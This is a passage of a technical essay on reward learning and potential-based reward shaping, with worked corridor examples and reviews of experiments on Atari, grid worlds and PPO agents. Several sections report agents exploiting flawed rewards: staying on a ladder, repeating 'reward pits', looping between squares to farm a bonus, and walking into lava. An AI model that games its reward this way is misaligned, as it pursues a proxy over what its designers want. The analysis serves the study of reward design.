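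Longer clips contain more of the reward itself, so the program would learn a mixture of reward and value. Marklund and colleagues expect severe misalignment in that case too, but they prove it only for single steps.

One remedy is to fit reward and value together. Marklund and Van Roy train on bootstrapped returns using two functions, one for the reward and one for the person's estimate of future reward, and keep only the first. Fu and colleagues similarly separated a learned reward from its shaping term, but here the person's beliefs may be wrong. If someone wrongly thinks the grid wraps round, the second function captures the high value they assign to the left edge, so the mistake doesn't distort the learned reward. In their simulations, the method recovered the reward function despite such mistakes. It needs suitable comparisons, however, because when people compare single steps from the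 same starting state, the reward R(s) cancels and their choices provide no information about it.

### Stuck on a ladder

The cases from actual training that Marklund and colleagues cite come from *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018). Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on nine video games without showing them the score. A network learned a reward from up to 6,800 comparisons of 1.7-second clips, while the agent trained on that reward and supplied new clips. They then froze reward networks from successful runs and used them to train new agents from scratch. In three games, Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents did much worse than the originals, and the learned reward rose during training as the real score collapsed.

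As Marklund and colleagues interpret the accompanying videos, the agent in Montezuma's Revenge has to use a ladder to get a key, but the learned reward is high while it climbs, and it stays on the ladder instead of continuing. In Private Eye, the agent moves left and right below a window where a suspect hides. It sometimes jumps and misses, which suggests to them that the network rewards nearly catching the suspect. They count this as a separate fault.

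The ladder fits the description of a means that became an end, but the account of human choices probably doesn't explain it. Most of the comparisons in these experiments came from a program that picked the clip with the higher game score and made no predictions about the future. Ibarz and colleagues froze the network from the best of several runs, and only one run per game used human labels, so the frozen networks almost certainly learned from the program's choices. Ibarz and colleagues blame imprecise timing, noting that the learned rewards matched the score well over long stretches but less well over short ones. This is plausible because a comparison of clips doesn't show which moment earned the points, so a network may also reward the moments just before.

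Their results with human labels are better evidence that people reward means in their choices. They told the labellers to judge only the outcome visible in each clip. In Pong and Breakout, the labellers still prioritised hitting the ball over scoring points, so the agent could sometimes gain by dropping the ball and getting an easy hit after the restart. Labellers also favoured clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction. This produced what the paper calls "reward pits", where the agent repeated fruitless behaviour.

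Persistent exploitation appeared only when the rewards were frozen. When labelling continued during training, people or the program could mark down the bad behaviour once it became common. That works in a game where the problem shows up in the score, or where a person can recognise it in a clip of under two seconds.

### Learned advantage used as reward

The same choices can lead to a harmless reward if the learned function rewards moves instead of states. Suppose someone at square B in the corridor prefers stepping right to C over stepping left to A. A program that can only attach reward to squares has to give C a higher reward than A, and the agent can collect that reward on every visit. A program that attaches reward to moves can assign 0 to stepping right and −0.17 to stepping left. These are the optimal advantages, equivalent to shaping with V\* as the potential, so they leave the best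 policy unchanged.

Knox and colleagues, in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, examine what happens when a program learns such advantages but treats them as reward. Learned advantages contain errors, and one that is hard to avoid is a constant added to every move's advantage. The data don't determine this constant because it doesn't change any comparison between clips of equal length.

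Adding the same number to every move's advantage doesn't affect an agent that simply takes the move with the highest learned advantage, but it may affect one that adds up advantages as if they were rewards. Suppose γ = 0.9. If the program has mistakenly added 0.2 to every move in the corridor, staying there becomes an added end, because shuttling between B and C returns 1.10 from B, while walking to the goal returns 0.38. If it has mistakenly subtracted 0.5, leaving the corridor becomes an added end, and an agent on A gets a higher return from falling into the pit (−1.31) than from walking to the goal (−1.36).

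Knox and colleagues predicted the direction of the effect from loops, which are paths that return to their starting state. An undiscounted agent will circle forever if any loop has a positive total of learned advantage, and will end the episode if every loop has a negative total. Whether either behavior is good depends on whether the task should end.

They tested the prediction in 90 tiny grid worlds. The best policy was to reach a final square in some worlds and to keep going forever in others. A program generated the preferences from the true advantages, with or without noise. They varied the number of preferences (10, 100 or 1,000) and the length of the clips (one or two steps), for 1,080 runs. Only 75 runs gave different scores for treating the advantages as reward and for acting on them directly. The prediction was right in 73 of those, and both agents were close to optimal in the other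 two.

So the mistake usually did no harm, at least in worlds of ten squares or fewer and with preferences that fitted the assumed model exactly. It even helped in a separate test on 100 grid worlds, where agents learned faster from the learned advantages than from the true reward, as one would expect from a reward that includes good shaping.

Letting clips run past the end of an episode, with zero reward after that point, partly fixes the undetermined number. Knox and colleagues found that this moved the best learned advantage in each state closer to zero, though not all the way. They also point out that common methods for fine-tuning language models avoid the problem by accident, because they treat each reply as a complete task, so the model can't accumulate learned reward by prolonging a conversation.

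### Adding ends on purpose

All of this supports the advice to reward only what one wants for its own sake, but that advice assumes the agent is good at finding the means. A limited agent can do better by the designer's own measure when it is given a reward that differs from that measure.

Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with a simulated animal on a six-by-six grid containing two boxes. A closed box holds food, but once the animal opens the box, the food escapes unless the animal eats it on the next step. The designer counts the meals eaten in a lifetime of 10,000 steps. The researchers simulated lifetimes under 54,000 reward functions. The best one gave 0.3 or 0.7 for having just eaten and 0.1 or 0.2 for being hungry beside a freshly opened box. Animals with this reward ran back and forth between the boxes and ate more than animals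 with the best function that rewarded only eating, which mostly waited by one box.

In a second version, the boxes stayed empty for the first half of the animal's 20,000-step lifetime. An animal rewarded only for eating had nothing to learn from during that time. The best reward again favoured opening boxes, so by the time the food appeared, an animal given that reward already knew where the boxes were and how to open them.

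Singh and colleagues see a parallel with evolution, which seems to have turned some means into ends. Hungry rats will sometimes explore an unfamiliar space instead of eating. In experiments, a signal that an animal has learned to associate with food loses its appeal if food stops following it, but the opportunity to explore keeps its appeal without being paired with food. This is close to the test of removing the task, because exploration remains worth pursuing even when it leads to nothing. Exploration became an end because it was useful to the animal's ancestors, but the animal doesn't pursue it as a means.

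The benefit depends on how the reward function balances keeping the boxes open against eating. Some of the other reward functions made the animals keep both boxes open even longer but eat less. Singh and colleagues found a good balance by counting meals under thousands of alternatives, which a designer can do only when simulation takes little compute and the real aim is easy to measure.

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, tied the benefit to specific limits of the agent. In one task, a bird searches three corridors for a worm it can see only when they are on the same square. Its planning method ignores which squares it has already searched. The table gives the worms eaten per step.

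| Agent | Worms per step |
|---|---|
| Moves at random | 0.0060 |
| Rewarded for eating only | 0.0000086 |
| Rewarded for eating and for actions it has not taken recently | 0.0745 |
| Remembers where it has searched and plans accordingly | 0.1153 |

The best mixture gave the novelty of an action nearly seven times the weight of eating. The added end made up for the bird's lack of memory, since a bird that prefers neglected actions keeps checking neglected places. Sorg and colleagues contrast this with reward shaping, which aims to reach a fixed final policy sooner. The bird should instead keep exploring, because each new worm appears in an unknown place.

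In another experiment they rewarded a jointed arm for the height of its tip, although the designer wanted the tip to cross a line as soon as possible. The best reward they found was roughly the height minus 0.1 at each step. Just below the line, at a height of 0.5, this reward is positive, so an agent that could hold the tip there would collect it indefinitely. The reward still improved results at all but the coarsest setting of the agent's value estimates. It probably did no harm because the arm is hard to hold still, so the task lacked the second property of sensitive tasks.

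The benefit also disappears as agents become more capable. In a version where the bird could always see the worm, Sorg and colleagues varied how many steps ahead it planned. Added rewards helped at intermediate depths, but once the bird planned at least eight steps ahead, enough to reach the worm from anywhere, no reward could improve on rewarding worms alone. They searched for a new reward at each depth, so they didn't test what happens if the designer keeps an old reward as the agent improves.

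The three-state task suggests an answer. Let M = 20 and ε = 0.01 again, let the proxy give a reward of 1 at the instrumental goal, and let the agent discount future rewards. The table gives the true average reward of the policy that is best for the agent.

| Discount factor | Agent with the base reward | Agent with the proxy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0 | 0.19 |
| 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.99 | 0.19 | −1 |

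With a discount factor of 0.04, the prize is too distant to justify the penalty of 1, so an agent with the base reward never leaves the common state. The proxy removes that penalty, so the agent goes on to collect the prize. At 0.50, the proxy makes no difference. Above about 0.96, the proxy produces the worst possible result, because the agent values future rewards enough to prefer an endless stream of small rewards at the instrumental goal.

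## What the learning rule does with a potential term

The shaping rewards for the paperclip detour cancel over the whole trip. But training changes a network's weights in many small updates, and a single update may include the 0.9 reward for taking the paperclip without the later negative rewards that offset it.

### Shaping as a first guess

*Q-learning* is the simplest case. The agent keeps a table with one estimate for every state and action, and corrects one entry after each step:

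Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compares two such agents. The first receives potential-based shaping rewards. The second receives only the base reward, but each entry in its table starts higher by the potential Φ(s) of its state. If both agents have the same experiences, they make the same corrections.

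The proof is by induction. At the start, the second table exceeds the first by Φ(s) in every state. Suppose it still does after some number of steps, and write Q for the first agent's table. The second agent's bracket is then

r + γ max (Q(s′, a′) + Φ(s′)) − Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

Since Φ(s′) is the same for every action, it can move outside the maximum:

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

This equals the first agent's bracket, including its shaping reward. Both entries therefore change by the same amount, and the tables still differ by Φ after this step and every later one.

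In this example, two agents take the paperclip detour from B with η = 0.5. The shaped agent's table starts at 0 everywhere. The other agent's table starts at 1 in states where the agent holds the paperclip and at 0 elsewhere.

| Step | Shaped reward | Shaped agent's entry | Other agent's entry | Change in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B → A, taking the paperclip | 0.9 | 0 → 0.45 | 0 → 0.45 | +0.45 |
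| A → B | −0.1 | 0 → −0.05 | 1 → 0.95 | −0.05 |
| B → C | −0.1 | 0 → −0.05 | 1 → 0.95 | −0.05 |
| C → goal | 0 | 0 → 0 | 1 → 1 | 0 |

After this trip, both agents rate stepping left from B at 0.45 and stepping right at 0, so both are inclined to fetch the paperclip again. The potential acted as an initial guess that paperclips are valuable. Once the agents have tried both moves enough times, the estimates settle at 0.73 for left and 0.90 for right, and the agents walk straight to the goal.

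But experience overwrites the guess only if the agent tries the alternatives. An agent that always takes the action it rates highest would step left from B on every later trip, because its estimate for stepping right would stay at 0. It would never learn that the detour is worse under the reward function.

Wiewiora also proved that two agents with the same experiences choose their next action with the same probabilities if their selection rule depends only on the differences between Q-values in a state. This covers the usual rules, including taking the best-rated action with occasional random moves, but not a rule that compares Q-values with a fixed threshold, because the two agents' Q-values differ in absolute level. Wiewiora proves the result for Q-learning and states that it extends to other temporal difference methods.

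*Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) objects that shaping and initialisation are equivalent only under "unrealistically strict conditions", because both agents must see the same sequence of samples. This seems too harsh for agents that store their values in a table. If two agents choose actions with the same probabilities after the same history, they will produce the same histories with the same probabilities. Requiring a table is the more restrictive condition, since a table lets the agent correct one entry without changing the others.

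The equivalence also explains why a perfect potential can fail to help. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) reports an experiment on a 25-by-25 grid with V\* as the potential, so the best actions earned a shaped reward of exactly zero and all others earned less. Three agents with this potential and the same best policy started from different Q-values. The agent that started at 0 learned quickly. The one that started at 1 had to try every action, possibly several times, before it could identify the good ones, and the one that started at −1 tended to repeat whichever poor action it had tried first. Neither of these two settled within 100,000 steps.

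### The policy gradient

Instead of reading its actions off a table, a network can adjust its policy directly. After an episode, the *policy gradient* method changes the weights θ for each action the agent took:

θ ← θ + η G_t ∇ log π(a_t | s_t)

Here π(a_t | s_t) is the probability the policy gave to the action, and the gradient ∇ log π points in the direction that makes the action more likely. G_t is the return from time t on, so a higher return moves the weights further in that direction.

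With potential-based shaping and a final potential of zero, the shaping rewards from time t on telescope to −Φ(s_t). The update therefore uses G_t − Φ(s_t) in place of G_t. The subtracted amount depends on the state but not on the action, and such a quantity is known as a *baseline*. Its average contribution to the update is zero, because the probabilities of all actions in a state always add up to 1:

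Σ π(a | s) ∇ log π(a | s) = Σ ∇π(a | s) = ∇ Σ π(a | s) = ∇1 = 0

Multiplying this by −Φ(s) still gives zero. On average, the potential neither favours nor disfavours any action.

Suppose the agent on B steps right with probability 0.5 and then walks straight to the goal. The return is 0.90 if it steps right and 0.73 if it steps left. A single weight controls this choice, and ∇ log π is +0.5 for right and −0.5 for left, so increasing the weight makes stepping right more likely.

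| Potential of B | Update after stepping right | Update after stepping left | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.450 | −0.365 | +0.043 |
| 0.8 | +0.050 | +0.036 | +0.043 |
| 1,000 | −499.550 | +499.636 | +0.043 |

The average is the same in every row, but the spread is very different. With a potential of 0.8, the update after either move makes the agent more likely to step right. With a potential of 1,000, whichever move the agent takes becomes far less likely next time, and only the tiny difference between the two updates favors stepping right.

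In *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023) prove that potential-based shaping leaves the expected update unchanged and can increase its variance. In a one-step task, the variance increases if the potential is more than twice the reward of every action. They add that using V\* as the potential may also increase the variance while the policy is still poor. In the corridor, V\* on A is 0.81, but a coin-flipping agent averages 0.17 from there, so using V\* as the potential increases the variance of its updates on A. A potential that would be ideal for a short-sighted agent can therefore make a policy-gradient agent's early updates noisier.

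Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) point out in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* that the discounted sum of shaped rewards is the original sum minus a baseline. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) applies the same derivation to language models. The shaped reward for a token is its log-probability under a model trained on demonstrations, which equals an underlying reward plus a difference of values. Training on the shaped reward gives the same expected gradient as training on the underlying reward.

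For language models, *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) requires a baseline to be independent of the response once the prompt is given. The average reward of the *other* sampled responses meets this condition. The average of the whole group doesn't, because it includes the response's own reward, but with eight responses this only multiplies the gradient by 7/8.

### The critic absorbs the potential

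Systems with an actor and a critic usually rely on the *one-step error*, which measures how much better a step turned out than the critic predicted:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Suppose the agent trains on shaped rewards and the critic has learned V − Φ. Then

δ′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ(V(s′) − Φ(s′)) − (V(s) − Φ(s)) = δ

Every potential cancels, so after every step the actor receives the same update as in the base task. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) give this identity and its conditions in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*. As before, the final potential must be zero and the program must handle time limits correctly. The program also must not rescale the rewards.

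A critic that starts at zero has not yet learned V − Φ. When the agent first takes the paperclip, the one-step error is 0.9, which makes the actor more likely to fetch it again. In Q-learning, the agent chooses actions from its table of value estimates, so correcting the estimates also corrects the policy. The actor's weights are separate from the critic's, so later updates have to reverse the early increase. Once the critic is accurate, fetching the paperclip gives an error of only −0.17, so the reversal may take several more trips to A.

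The potential also remains in the critic for as long as shaping continues. Wherever the agent holds the paperclip, the critic's prediction is lower by 1. If the designer switches off shaping but keeps the critic, taking the paperclip produces an error of about −1.07 instead of −0.17. Until the critic adjusts, training pushes the agent away from paperclips much harder than the base task warrants. So a potential could leave behind an aversion to the thing it rewarded as easily as a liking for it.

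### Critics that miss the potential

Bahrpeyma warns against assuming Wiewiora's equivalence for nonlinear networks. A version of it does hold if the second agent adds a fixed Φ(s) to its network's output instead of starting from different weights. Both agents then have the same errors and gradients, so their weights change identically. But in both cases the network has to learn the value minus the potential, which it may be unable to do.

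Suppose the critic's input doesn't include whether the agent holds the paperclip. If the agent has rarely fetched it, the critic will predict roughly the base values on every square. How much this matters depends on how far ahead the actor's update looks. The method of Schulman and colleagues adds up successive one-step errors with an extra discount λ:

δ₀ + γλδ₁ + (γλ)²δ₂ + …

With λ = 1, this is the full return minus the critic's estimate, and with λ = 0 it is just the first error. Here is what the actor learns about fetching the paperclip from B if the critic predicts the base values throughout.

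| λ | Shaping credited to the fetch | Estimated advantage of the fetch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.90 | +0.73 |
| 0.5 | +0.74 | +0.57 |
| 0.95 | +0.12 | −0.05 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.17 |

At λ = 0, the actor learns to fetch the paperclip because the later losses are never credited to the decision that led to them. At λ = 0.95, the fetch looks slightly bad, but less bad than it should. With complete returns (λ = 1), the critic's mistake is harmless on average because its prediction for B is then only a baseline.

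Schulman and colleagues showed the general result behind this table, that λ below 1 biases the update only when the critic is inaccurate. It is an inference that a real network acquires a lasting preference this way. Khabibullaev and Dandekar trained agents that saw only a small patch of a grid, while the program computed the potential from the whole map. They suggest that the critic's failure to learn V − Φ may explain why agents in some runs never learned the task, but they didn't test this.

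The evidence is better for a similar problem that doesn't involve shaping. *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (Liu, Meng et al., 2026) studied agents that train in several versions of an environment with one critic. If the critic can't distinguish the versions, it predicts a single average value. This prediction is too low in the easy versions, where poor actions look good, and too high in the hard ones, where even the best action can look bad. Giving only the critic a label for the version improved scores on unseen levels of 16 video games by 40.8%. A hidden potential shifts the values in the same way, so it could plausibly cause the same problem.

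### Shared layers

Actors and critics often share their first layers, which turn an observation, such as an image, into features. Both then train the same weights for different purposes, which can conflict. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that if the critic dominates, the features may become good for predicting returns but poor for choosing actions.

Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how different the actor's and critic's needs are. They trained agents on procedurally generated games, with either shared or separate layers for the actor and critic. Compared with the shared features, the actor's separate features contained 20% less information about which training level the agent was in, and the critic's contained 35% more. Information about the level helps to predict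 the return, but it also makes it easier for the actor to memorise the levels instead of learning something that transfers.

Interference can also be severe. *A New Perspective on Transformers in Online Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control* (2025) reports that training degraded when the actor and critic both updated a shared transformer. Training stayed stable when each had its own transformer or when only the actor updated the shared one.

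A potential changes what the critic must predict, so in a network with shared layers it can change the features available to the actor. To predict V − Φ, the network has to represent whether the agent is holding a paperclip, which would be irrelevant without the potential once the agent has one. The actor might then come to depend on that feature, though a network can represent paperclips without preferring them. This dependence is an inference, since none of these experiments used a potential.

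### Rescaled rewards

Many programs divide rewards by a running estimate of their typical size to keep updates in a manageable range. Dividing every reward by the same number does no harm, because a difference of potentials divided by 10 is still a difference of potentials. But the estimate changes during training, so rewards received at different times can be divided by different numbers.

If the divisor is 1 when the agent takes the paperclip and 2 afterwards, the discounted later losses shrink from 0.9 to 0.45, and the agent keeps a net reward of 0.45 for the detour. The prize also shrinks, so the detour returns about 0.81 in total. That is better than walking straight to the goal if the divisor also doubles after the first step of that walk, which then returns 0.45, but worse if the divisor stays at 1 and the walk returns 0.90. A jump this large within one episode is unlikely once training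 is under way, so the effect should usually be small. It could be larger early on, when the program has little data.

Exact cancellation fails for arithmetic reasons, but it is less clear how much the failure matters in practice. Khabibullaev and Dandekar used rescaled rewards and list the scale of the shaping term as another untested explanation for their failed runs. Bahrpeyma suggests monitoring the base reward and the shaping term separately, so a designer can at least see when the scale of one is affecting the other.

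### Same average, different training

A potential changes the variance of the policy gradient but not its average at a given policy. However, the agent never takes the average update. It samples an action, updates its weights, and then samples from the changed policy, so two methods with the same average update at a given policy may soon be at different policies. These individual updates matter to anyone who thinks that reward reinforces whatever computations led to an action.

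Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, showed how much the baseline can matter. One of their tasks had a single choice between two options, with rewards of 1 and 0. They used the *natural policy gradient*, a variant that makes larger changes when the chosen action was unlikely. Subtracting a baseline of −1 turned the rewards into 2 and 1, so even the worse option became more likely each time the agent chose it. The agent settled on the worse option in 5%, 14% or 22% of runs, depending on the step size.

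This result applies to shaping. If an episode lasts one step and its starting state has a potential of −1, shaping adds 1 to the reward for either option, as a baseline of −1 would. The shaped and unshaped tasks have the same best policy and expected gradient, but the potential can contribute to an agent permanently choosing the wrong option.

Chung and colleagues also compared two baselines that gave the same variance, one too low and one too high. The low baseline made agents commit quickly to whatever they had tried, while the high one kept them trying alternatives. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) proves that subtracting the current policy's value makes the natural policy gradient reach the best policy with probability 1, given a suitable step size. The variance is unbounded with or without this baseline. The baseline helps by making the updates less aggressive,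 so the agent doesn't stop trying the best action.

Ordinary policy gradients are less sensitive to the choice of baseline. Liu and colleagues compared three baselines in simple choice tasks and proved that, with any fixed step size, the agent eventually learns the best option under all three. The choice still affected how learning progressed, and the policies were far apart after 100 updates.

Over many steps, the route also determines what data the agent trains on. An agent drawn towards the paperclip early on visits A more often and C less often, so its network is trained more on A. Garcin and colleagues found that even a separate critic, through its role as a baseline, influences which data the agent collects. They warn that some ways of training the critic improve its predictions but may keep the policy from reaching the optimum. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid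 Locomotion* (2023) likewise notes that in theory shaping leaves the gradient unchanged, but the choice of network and exploration method can still keep an agent from reaching the best policy in reasonable time.

### Stopping early

Training also has to stop at some point. In the Q-learning example, an agent that stopped training after its first trip would prefer the detour, because it had seen the immediate gain but had not yet learned that going straight was better. Even without approximation, its estimates would still contain the first guess, because the agent would have had too little experience to correct that guess.

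How long this takes depends on the potential. A large potential starts the estimates farther from their final values, and each estimate can improve only as the estimates it builds on improve. Wiewiora cites earlier results showing that in tasks with a goal, initial Q-values that are too low can make the time to find the goal grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. Optimistic initial values avoid this in deterministic environments. A potential that gives low values to the right route could therefore affect the result of any training run of practical length, even though unlimited exploration would eventually remove the effect.

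It is also harder to judge whether a network has trained long enough, because its performance may level off on the states it visits often while its estimates for other states are still poor. A preference left over from early shaping could then go unnoticed until the environment changes. This is plausible, but it is again an inference from the mechanism.

### Potentials and plain bonuses

Without these departures, a potential has no effect on the actor. If two networks start with the same weights and training follows the exact policy gradient, they receive the same updates even if only one is trained with the potential. They therefore end up with the same weights and behave identically, even in environments that neither encountered during training. This is a stronger result than sharing an optimal policy, since two networks can both act optimally in training and still generalise differently.

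A correctly implemented potential can therefore give the actor a lasting preference only through an inaccurate critic, shared layers, truncated returns, rescaling, changes in sampling and exploration, or insufficient training. A plain bonus can do so without any of these. The next example again uses the agent on B that steps right with probability 0.5 and then walks straight to the goal.

| Reward | Return after stepping right | Return after stepping left | Average update |
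|---|---|---|---|
| Base reward | 0.90 | 0.73 | +0.043 |
| With any potential | 0.90 − Φ(B) | 0.73 − Φ(B) | +0.043 |
| With a bonus of 0.1 per step right | 1.09 | 0.97 | +0.029 |
| With a bonus of 0.5 per step right | 1.85 | 1.95 | −0.025 |

The bonus of 0.5 reverses the expected update because the detour through A includes an extra step to the right. The bonus of 0.1 leaves the best policy unchanged but still alters the update by about a third. This direct effect on the weights occurs even with a perfect critic and unlimited data.

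## Experiments with networks trained on potential-based rewards

Real training departs from the exact policy gradient, and only experiments can show how much this matters. Khabibullaev and Dandekar ran the most tightly controlled experiments. They fixed their main comparisons and statistical tests before starting, and within each task they changed only the reward.

### Walls, lava and a limited view

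The agents had to cross a 9-by-9 grid from one corner to the opposite corner. In SimpleCrossing, a wall with one opening stands in the way. In LavaCrossing, the barrier is a line of lava with one opening, and stepping into the lava ends the episode with no reward. Each episode has a new map. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1 minus a deduction for each step taken, and an episode lasts at most 324 steps.

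The agent sees only a patch of 7 by 7 or 5 by 5 squares and has no memory. It learns by PPO (proximal policy optimisation), an actor–critic method that limits how far each update can change the policy. The discount factor is 0.99.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar tried two main potentials. Each is minus the distance to the goal divided by the distance at the start, so it rises from −1 at the start to 0 at the goal. One uses the straight-line distance and the other uses the shortest path around the obstacles. As a control, they also tried a plain bonus that rewards getting closer in a straight line without penalizing moving away, the same one-sided reward that made the simulated bicycle circle in 1998. They ran each combination they tested ten times, for a total of 160 runs of 3 million steps each.

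### What the agent receives at each step

PPO learns from the rewards of single steps and short stretches, so Khabibullaev and Dandekar split the shaping term in two:

F = [Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (γ − 1)Φ(s′)

The first part rewards progress. The second, per-step part is positive here because the potentials are negative, and the agent receives it even when it stands still. An agent turning on the spot at the start collects 0.01 per step, which adds up to 3.24 over a full episode without discounting. A successful trip of 20 steps collects only about 0.1 from this part. Discounting restores the balance almost exactly, but the undiscounted totals show what kind of rewards the network receives during training.

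Lava creates a larger distortion. It ends the episode, so its potential must be zero. Halfway to the goal the straight-line potential is −0.5, so stepping into the lava gives a shaping reward of 0 + 0.5 = 0.5, while the best step towards the goal gives about 0.12. An agent that walks on to the goal also collects a discounted total of 0.5 in shaping reward from there, but it is spread over the remaining steps, whereas an agent that dies receives it all at once. Dying is still the worse choice because the agent misses the reward for reaching the goal, but an agent that has never reached the goal has never experienced that reward. Khabibullaev and Dandekar predicted that shaping would increase deaths early in training.

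The plain bonus fails in a more familiar way, by rewarding the agent for stepping back and forth between two neighbouring squares. Each round trip takes six actions, counting the turns, and yields about 0.118. Repeating the trip forever has a discounted value of about 2.0, while the task's own reward never exceeds 1.

### Results on the two grids

The main measure was the area under the success curve, which is the success rate averaged over training. The tests used maps that the agents had not trained on and gave no shaping rewards.

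| | No shaping | Straight-line potential | Shortest-path potential | Plain bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LavaCrossing, 7 × 7 view | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.84 | 0.00 |
| LavaCrossing, 5 × 5 view | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.79 | – |
| SimpleCrossing, 7 × 7 view | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.00 |
| SimpleCrossing, 5 × 5 view | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.65 | – |
| *Early deaths in lava, 7 × 7 view* | 22.5% | 53.3% | 28.9% | 7.7% |
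| *Early deaths in lava, 5 × 5 view* | 18.7% | 58.2% | 43.0% | – |

On LavaCrossing, the shortest-path potential beat both the straight-line potential and no shaping, by 0.27 to 0.39. The smallest of these gains was barely significant (p = 0.0499), but the same comparison was much clearer with the smaller view (p = 0.007). The unshaped agent's difficulty was finding the opening. In 88% of its final episodes that ran out of time, it ended on the near side of the lava. The shortest-path potential leads the agent through the opening, while the straight-line potential often points at the lava.

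The straight-line potential never did better than no shaping, and on SimpleCrossing with the small view it did clearly worse (p = 0.002). As predicted, it also more than doubled the share of episodes that ended in lava during the first 500,000 steps. Lowering the potential on squares next to the lava, as a warning, didn't help. The likely reason, from the arithmetic, is that lowering a square's potential increases the reward the agent receives for stepping from it into the lava.

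None of the 20 runs with the plain bonus learned either task. Nearly every test episode ended in a loop. On LavaCrossing, looping kept these agents out of the lava, so they had the fewest early deaths but never succeeded. Most runs with the straight-line potential, which uses the same distances, did learn. Penalizing retreat as well as rewarding approach therefore made a very large difference to what PPO learned, as the theorem would lead one to expect.

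### Loops that the theorem rules out

The shortest-path potential had a separate failure on SimpleCrossing with the small view. Seven of its ten runs ended with success rates of 94% or more, but the other three never learned the task and went round in loops. Every unshaped run learned it. In those three failed runs, episodes that ran out of time collected an undiscounted reward of 2.51 to 2.77, compared with about 2.1 for episodes that reached the goal. This suggests that the per-step part of the reward caused the failure.

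To test that, Khabibullaev and Dandekar added 1 to the potential of every state except the final ones. This changed the shaping reward for standing still from slightly positive to slightly negative. Two of ten runs still never learned, and loops were about as common as before. The researchers concluded that the per-step part alone doesn't explain the failure, and left the cause open.

The shift also changes the reward for the last step, which weakens the test. The start is 12 steps from the goal, so entering the goal from the next square now gives a shaping reward of −11/12, or about −0.92. The prize for a 20-step trip is about 0.94, so the two nearly cancel and the agent receives almost nothing when it reaches the goal. The repaired runs may have failed because of this cancellation, while the original runs failed because of the per-step part. Khabibullaev and Dandekar chose this experiment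 after seeing the loops and describe it as exploratory.

They had also expected shaping to help more when the agent sees less. They detected no difference in how much it helped between the two views, but their intervals were too wide to rule out a moderate one.

### A constant that changes learning

Adding the same number to the potential of every non-final state says nothing new about which states are promising. Müller and Kudenko showed that it can nevertheless decide whether an agent learns. They looked at the first update in Q-learning, when every entry in the table still has its initial value Q₀. The entry for an action rises if

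R′ > (1 − γ)Q₀

where R′ is the shaped reward, and falls otherwise. A good shaping term should raise the entries for steps that make progress and lower the rest. If the task charges 1 for every step and Q₀ is zero, a small reward for progress can't do this, because the total stays negative and every entry falls.

Their remedy is to lower the potential by b/(1 − γ) everywhere except in final states, which adds b to the reward for every step that doesn't end the episode. The right b cancels the task's constant reward and accounts for the initial Q-values. They tried this on a square grid with a single prize at the goal, using three initial values. In each case, only the matching shift let the agent find the best route within 250,000 steps, even though the potential always ranked every square correctly.

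They then used DQN, a form of Q-learning in which a neural network replaces the table, on two standard control tasks. In Cart Pole, the agent earns 1 for each step that it keeps a pole upright, and the potential measured how upright the pole was. In Mountain Car, it loses 1 for each step until a car reaches a hilltop, and the potential was the car's speed. Under the rule, b should be about −1 for Cart Pole and +1 for Mountain Car. In Cart Pole, every b of zero or less made learning faster than no shaping, and every positive b left performance near zero. In Mountain Car, the agent solved the task reliably only with a b of 0 or 1, and 1 gave the best policies.

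The final step helps to explain why the two tasks need opposite signs. With γ = 0.99, setting b to +1 lowers the potential by 100, so the step that ends the episode adds about 100 to the reward. In Mountain Car, an episode ends early only when the car reaches the top. In Cart Pole, it ends early when the pole falls or the cart leaves the track, so the agent is rewarded for failing, as it was for stepping into lava. The best policy is still the same under every shift.

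### Verdicts from 2023

Before these studies, in 2023, Gupta and colleagues reported that potential-based shaping often significantly impairs performance. They proposed learning how to mix the base reward and the hint instead. An inner procedure trains a policy on the mixture. An outer procedure scores that policy on the base reward alone and adjusts the mixture, reducing a harmful hint's weight to zero if necessary. This replaces the guarantee for arbitrary hints with a check on results.

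In the same year, *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* compared the two forms of shaping on a simulated running robot. The base reward covered speed, turning and smooth use of the motors. Three extra terms rewarded an upright body, a body height of 0.60 metres, and straight, symmetrical legs. Ten runs added these terms directly at every step, ten added them as differences of potentials, and ten used only the base reward.

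The potential form was only marginally faster than the others, but it left the designer less to tune. It gave similar results when the experimenters varied the weight of each term from a tenth to ten times its normal value. Large direct rewards made the robots satisfy the extra terms at the expense of running. Rewarding an upright body was especially harmful, because a runner has to lean into turns. The variance of the base reward between runs was 0.95 with the potential form, 1.91 with direct rewards and 2.03 with no shaping.

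### Curiosity that cancels

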